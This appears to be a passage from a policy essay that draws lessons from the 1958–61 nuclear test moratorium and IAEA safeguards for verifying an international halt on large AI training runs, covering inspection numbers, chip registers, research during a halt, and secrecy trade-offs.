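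A seismograph can record an explosion from thousands of kilometres away, outside the suspected country. A satellite can find a data centre, but most ways of checking what its chips are doing need instruments inside the building. Test-ban negotiators wanted inspectors only for events that seismographs could not explain, whereas an AI agreement would need access for almost every check. This may be why Baker and colleagues based their framework on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The IAEA is the better guide to counting declared chips, while the moratorium is more useful as an example of research under time pressure.

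### Starting before the halt

ARPA spent only about an eighth of Vela's first two years of funding during the first twenty months of the moratorium. Six weeks after testing resumed, it hired a company to run its data centre. If an AI halt began before anyone had funded the research, it could also end before most of the results arrived.

The field of AI verification is small. Fist thinks he has dealt with nearly everyone working on the engineering, and puts their number below 50. About 40 people attended the workshop on verification plans that *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes, and Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) also describes a small group of engineers. Expanding the field would be expensive. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, estimates that inspectors of nuclear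 and chemical plants earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

New chips would take longest. Chipmakers fix a design about a year before production starts, and Fist expects another year to pass before the new chips make up most of the world's computing capacity. The process would therefore take about two years even if the design were ready today. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, who took part in the same interview, thinks monitoring equipment that can resist government tampering is well over a year away. Two years would have fitted into the moratorium's 34 months, but not into Anthropic's six-week delay or the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. The ten-year halt on training that two of its proposers explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*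 would leave plenty of time.

However, verifiers may not need new chips to begin. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but argue that physical inspection can often replace them. Fist thinks features on existing chips, combined with human inspectors, could support a basic system within a year, though an operator could easily break it.

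He also reports a calculation that about 10,000 inspections a year would give 90 per cent confidence that the world's roughly 20 million AI chips are where they should be. The IAEA makes about 3,000 inspections a year. He does not explain the calculation. In a simple version, where each inspection checks one chip chosen at random, 10,000 inspections would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip if about 4,600 were missing. That many H100s would take about two months to perform 10^25 operations.

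The inspectors would first need a register to choose from, and public sources place only about 15 per cent of the world's chips in known buildings. Compiling the register is slow but needs no new science, much like the recount of Soviet earthquakes, which could have begun years earlier than it did.

Vela's slow start is only one case, and a government in a hurry might start faster. The lead time for chips comes from how factories schedule production, so it does not depend on this history.

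### Trying out the methods

Seismologists needed nuclear explosions to learn how strong a signal a given yield produces, but the three powers had agreed to stop them. AI researchers are in a better position. Amodo is building its pilot with ordinary H200 chips, and Kimpson measured real training by running a small model. Most proposed limits start far above runs of that size. Even under a ban on all training, an engineer could run the usual calculations on random data. The chips should draw much the same current, and the resulting model would be useless.

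Nobody knows how well the monitoring methods work across 100,000 chips, and small runs may miss problems that appear only at that scale. A verifier might therefore want one very large run during the halt, but rivals would suspect it for the same reason that the Soviet delegation suspected the American seismic shots. The 1960 safeguard of using only old, proven designs would work better for AI. American officials could not show Soviet scientists an old bomb without revealing how to build one, but some AI developers publish a model's code, data and weights. An operator could retrain such a model in front of observers and then erase the result, though the operator would still gain some practice in running a large cluster.

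Methods that nobody has invented yet are a more serious difficulty. Unfamiliar disguises already defeat some classifiers. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run, for example by using more computing on each answer. American physicists made a comparable mistake when they expected an explosion in salt to produce a weak signal and it produced a strong one. They could correct their estimate after a single shot because salt behaves the same way next time, but an operator who learns that a verifier has recognised one disguise can try another.

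### Research that continues during a halt

Richards and Zavales describe a panel under Bethe that in 1962 studied the Soviet test series of the previous autumn. The panel found that the Soviet Union had made sizable gains, including lighter weapons for a given yield, and had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. The American laboratories had also worked on designs, but Harold Agnew of Los Alamos later recalled that they could not even buy cable, in case it looked like they planned to resume testing.

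A halt that applies only to large training runs would leave AI researchers just as free to prepare. They could look for better training methods with small experiments, which use little computing and give satellites and power meters almost nothing to detect. If they halved the computing needed to train a given model every year, they would need about a seventh of the original amount after 34 months. After ten years, a run of 10^27 operations would shrink to about 10^24, which 100 H100 chips in a shipping container could finish in about nine months. The researchers who want a ten-year pause acknowledged in Mint that how long a pause could last depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

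The halving rate is only an illustration, and a halt would probably slow progress. Some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and researchers can't find out which without large runs. Weapons designers had the same problem, and the Bethe panel of 1958 expected them to stockpile untested designs. AI companies might also stockpile untested improvements and try many at once when the halt ended.

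Halting chip production along with training would at least keep companies from having far more chips when the halt ends. Requiring them to resume in stages, with notice, would address the sudden jump at resumption more directly. No agreement required notice in 1961, and the Soviet Union gave one day's notice before resuming nuclear tests.

This comparison gets some support from Iraq, which secretly pursued nuclear weapons while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared plants. But Iraq was breaking a treaty, whereas Soviet weapons research during the moratorium broke no promise, and neither would AI research that a halt didn't cover.

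### Problems arrive first

The October 1958 shots and the cavity theory had both cast doubt on the Geneva system by March 1959. The surface-wave method that solved most of the identification problem took until the later 1960s to develop.

There is a plausible reason for this order. Latter and his colleagues could show by calculation that a cavity might hide an explosion, but nobody measured the effect with a nuclear device until 1966. An attacker needs only one trick that works, while the designers of a monitoring system have to deal with all of them. AI verification has the same imbalance, so the first results from a serious testing programme will probably look discouraging. Critics of an agreement will be able to quote whatever the government-funded team testing Lucid's racks breaks.

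In the Center for Humane Technology interview, Egan says the test ban was slowed by early arguments, from a RAND physicist and others, that seismologists could not definitively tell an explosion from an earthquake. This combines two separate disputes. The doubts about earthquakes came mainly from Air Force seismologists, while RAND contributed the idea that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Egan is right that both gave opponents of a ban useful arguments.

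Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to present every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it. He wants tests to be openly funded and independently replicated, with agreement beforehand on what kind of cheat they simulate. For sensitive tests, a trusted panel would keep the methods secret and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. Such a panel might have helped in 1959, when supporters and opponents could each choose between a tenfold and a three-hundredfold reduction. The Berkner panel had some of these features, but one government chose all its members.

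Finding problems early is still better than finding them late. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA's first comprehensive safeguards covered only the nuclear sites that governments declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in buildings next to inspected ones, and the inspectors learned of it only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then gave the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Learning of this weakness from a discouraging test in the 1960s would have been much less dangerous.

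### Estimates can err either way

Romney's 1959 forecast of unidentified earthquakes was far too pessimistic, and specialists were much more confident ten years later. Console's *The GSE Story* cites a 1969 study by seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. The seismologists judged that explosions of 10 kt or more were easy to detect anywhere, and that stations could detect those of 1 to 10 kt in most regions, depending on the geology.

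Early doubts about seismic detection were exaggerated, but that doesn't mean early doubts about AI verification are too, because the IAEA made the opposite mistake. Baker lists several assumptions behind its first comprehensive safeguards, including that national intelligence agencies would find secret plants and that most countries could not master the whole process of making nuclear fuel. Both were too optimistic. The errors may have run in opposite directions because Romney underestimated how much information the Earth's own vibrations carry, while the IAEA's designers underestimated how hard governments would try to hide.

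Estimates of how well an AI halt could be verified might be too pessimistic about finding large sites, because researchers have worked only from public sources and governments also have spies and customs records. The same estimates might be too optimistic about recognising training, because many of the good results come from a few chips in a laboratory. Improvements in training will also keep reducing the size of the run that verifiers must find. By contrast, early US estimates of how well Soviet tests could be monitored improved partly because the number of Soviet earthquakes stayed the same while seismologists learned to count them.

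A sensible precaution is to state each estimate as a range and set a date for revising it. In the 1959 dispute, a range would have been more useful than the rival formulas, because later measurements in Nevada fell between their estimates.

### Deciding how much is enough

Negotiators bargained over three or seven inspections without agreeing on a standard for adequate verification. Daley lists questions that the parties to an AI agreement would have to answer to set such a standard. The most important are how large a secret training run the system must detect, how likely it must be to detect one, and how quickly.

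The standard might be a 90 per cent chance of detecting any undeclared run of 10^26 operations before it is half finished. That standard would determine how many inspectors and instruments were needed, and better technology would automatically reduce the number, as it would have under the American 30 per cent formula in 1960. Speed of detection deserves more attention in an AI halt than it got in the test-ban talks. A seismograph detects a bomb test after the fact, which is usually soon enough because a country needs time to turn a test into a weapon, but a model can be copied as soon as it finishes training.

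Broader evidence also suggests that governments set such standards by political judgment. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged only about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, while the Open Skies treaty, which lets countries fly observation aircraft over one another, scored 36. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. They produced the scores at a two-day event and chose the weights themselves, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, the result is consistent with Gallagher's history and with the Reagan administration's harsher verdict on measurements that Nixon and Ford had accepted.

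That verdict also shows the main weakness of agreeing on a standard early, which is that a later government can reject it. The standard can also go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held since 1997, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A cheat could also use a published standard to work out how small a run to attempt. This is manageable if runs below the limit are not dangerous, but someone has to keep checking that they aren't.

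### Testing together

The scientists in Technical Working Group II split along national lines over data that one side had collected with instruments the other side rejected. Daley concludes that rivals should test AI monitoring methods together before they take up negotiating positions.

Two precedents support him. The Group of Scientific Experts began its trials years before governments negotiated the 1996 treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment as proof that adversaries can develop verification methods together while competing in weapons. However, that experiment took place fourteen years after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty it was meant to help verify.

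Joint research during the moratorium broke down after the Paris summit, but Soviet scientists had already refused for political reasons to study explosions in underground cavities. Joint testing is most likely to leave out the politically awkward question it needs to answer.

Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing than the Group of Scientific Experts' two decades, perhaps starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Fist proposes that OpenAI and Anthropic first try to verify each other's training at a test data centre. That would be quick, and both companies have asked for a way to slow down, but it would not show whether a Chinese government would trust the result.

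Egan wants experts from other countries involved for this reason. She recalls that after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in 2020, China blocked Australian goods on supposedly technical grounds, including traces of metal in live lobsters. Australia's own tests found nothing wrong, but this made little difference. Arms control practice gives her some support. In the database of 33 treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, inspectors came from an international organisation in 47.4 per cent of cases under treaties among many countries, but in only 4.9 per cent under treaties between two. Washington and Moscow usually inspected each other. A purely American and Chinese agreement would probably follow that pattern, leaving no neutral inspectorate to settle disputes and making shared test results more valuable.

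### Secrets and access

Kennedy was willing to hide almost everything on an inspector's route except the site itself, and Khrushchev still would not go above three visits. For AI, Daley makes a more ambitious argument, that a better monitor can make agreement harder. It works as a loop:

1. A government fears that monitoring will reveal more than whether it is complying, so it limits the data it hands over.
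2. With less data, the other side is less sure about compliance.
3. Better analysis recovers some of that certainty, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data.
4. The inspected government then assumes the worst and offers less, while the other side asks for more.
5. Domestic opponents point to the remaining uncertainty and demand a higher standard, which requires still more access.

Even a series of simple reports confirming that chips are following the rules might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A government would also have to consider what a future AI system could work out from stored records.

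The test-ban talks support the first half of this argument better than the second. Soviet fear of spying limited access, which left the Americans uncertain. But better seismographs were not more useful for spying, because they mostly record earthquakes and explosions. As the instruments and the earthquake counts improved, the Americans asked for fewer inspections. Daley's loop requires analysis that improves both spying and monitoring. AI could plausibly provide that, but the evidence will have to come from studying AI.

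Daley's remedy is what he calls filterability, meaning the inspected side can check exactly what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya and colleagues' design includes a small example, an optical splitter that gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. Daley admits that nobody knows whether filterability can work for a whole system against a hostile government.

Baker is more hopeful. For each of the main obstacles to verifying AI agreements through chips (secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents), he looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame one at least as hard. He has good examples on secrecy. Nearly every country tells the IAEA where its nuclear energy plants are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Under the New START treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid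 their design. The three treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia that had extensive inspections allowed between 10 and 28 a year, well above the numbers Kennedy and Khrushchev disagreed over. Fist adds the example of an X-ray scanner at Soviet missile factories, which measured the width of each missile without revealing the rest of its design.

Baker compares the obstacles one at a time, but Daley argues that solving one can worsen another. The covers worked because an inspector could count warheads without seeing inside them. In a data centre, the code that would prove a violation may be the code the company most wants to hide. Baker also draws his comparisons from systems that governments accepted, so he gives little weight to the inspections they rejected in 1963.

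Baker's conclusion depends on preparing a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing what they compute, and a limited verification system that governments can strengthen later. Evidence from several treaties supports starting small. The IAEA began with research reactors, and Washington and Moscow accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. In 1958, by contrast, the experts designed a complete worldwide network that governments never built. By this reasoning, three inspections and three sealed stations might have been a useful beginning in 1963, if the Senate had accepted them.

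Verification systems that start small can also stay small. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, the IAEA could adopt some improvements by majority vote, but those that needed approval from national legislatures took years longer and still apply to fewer countries. The first agreement on AI would need to specify who can extend its checks, and by what vote, before anyone knows which checks will be needed.
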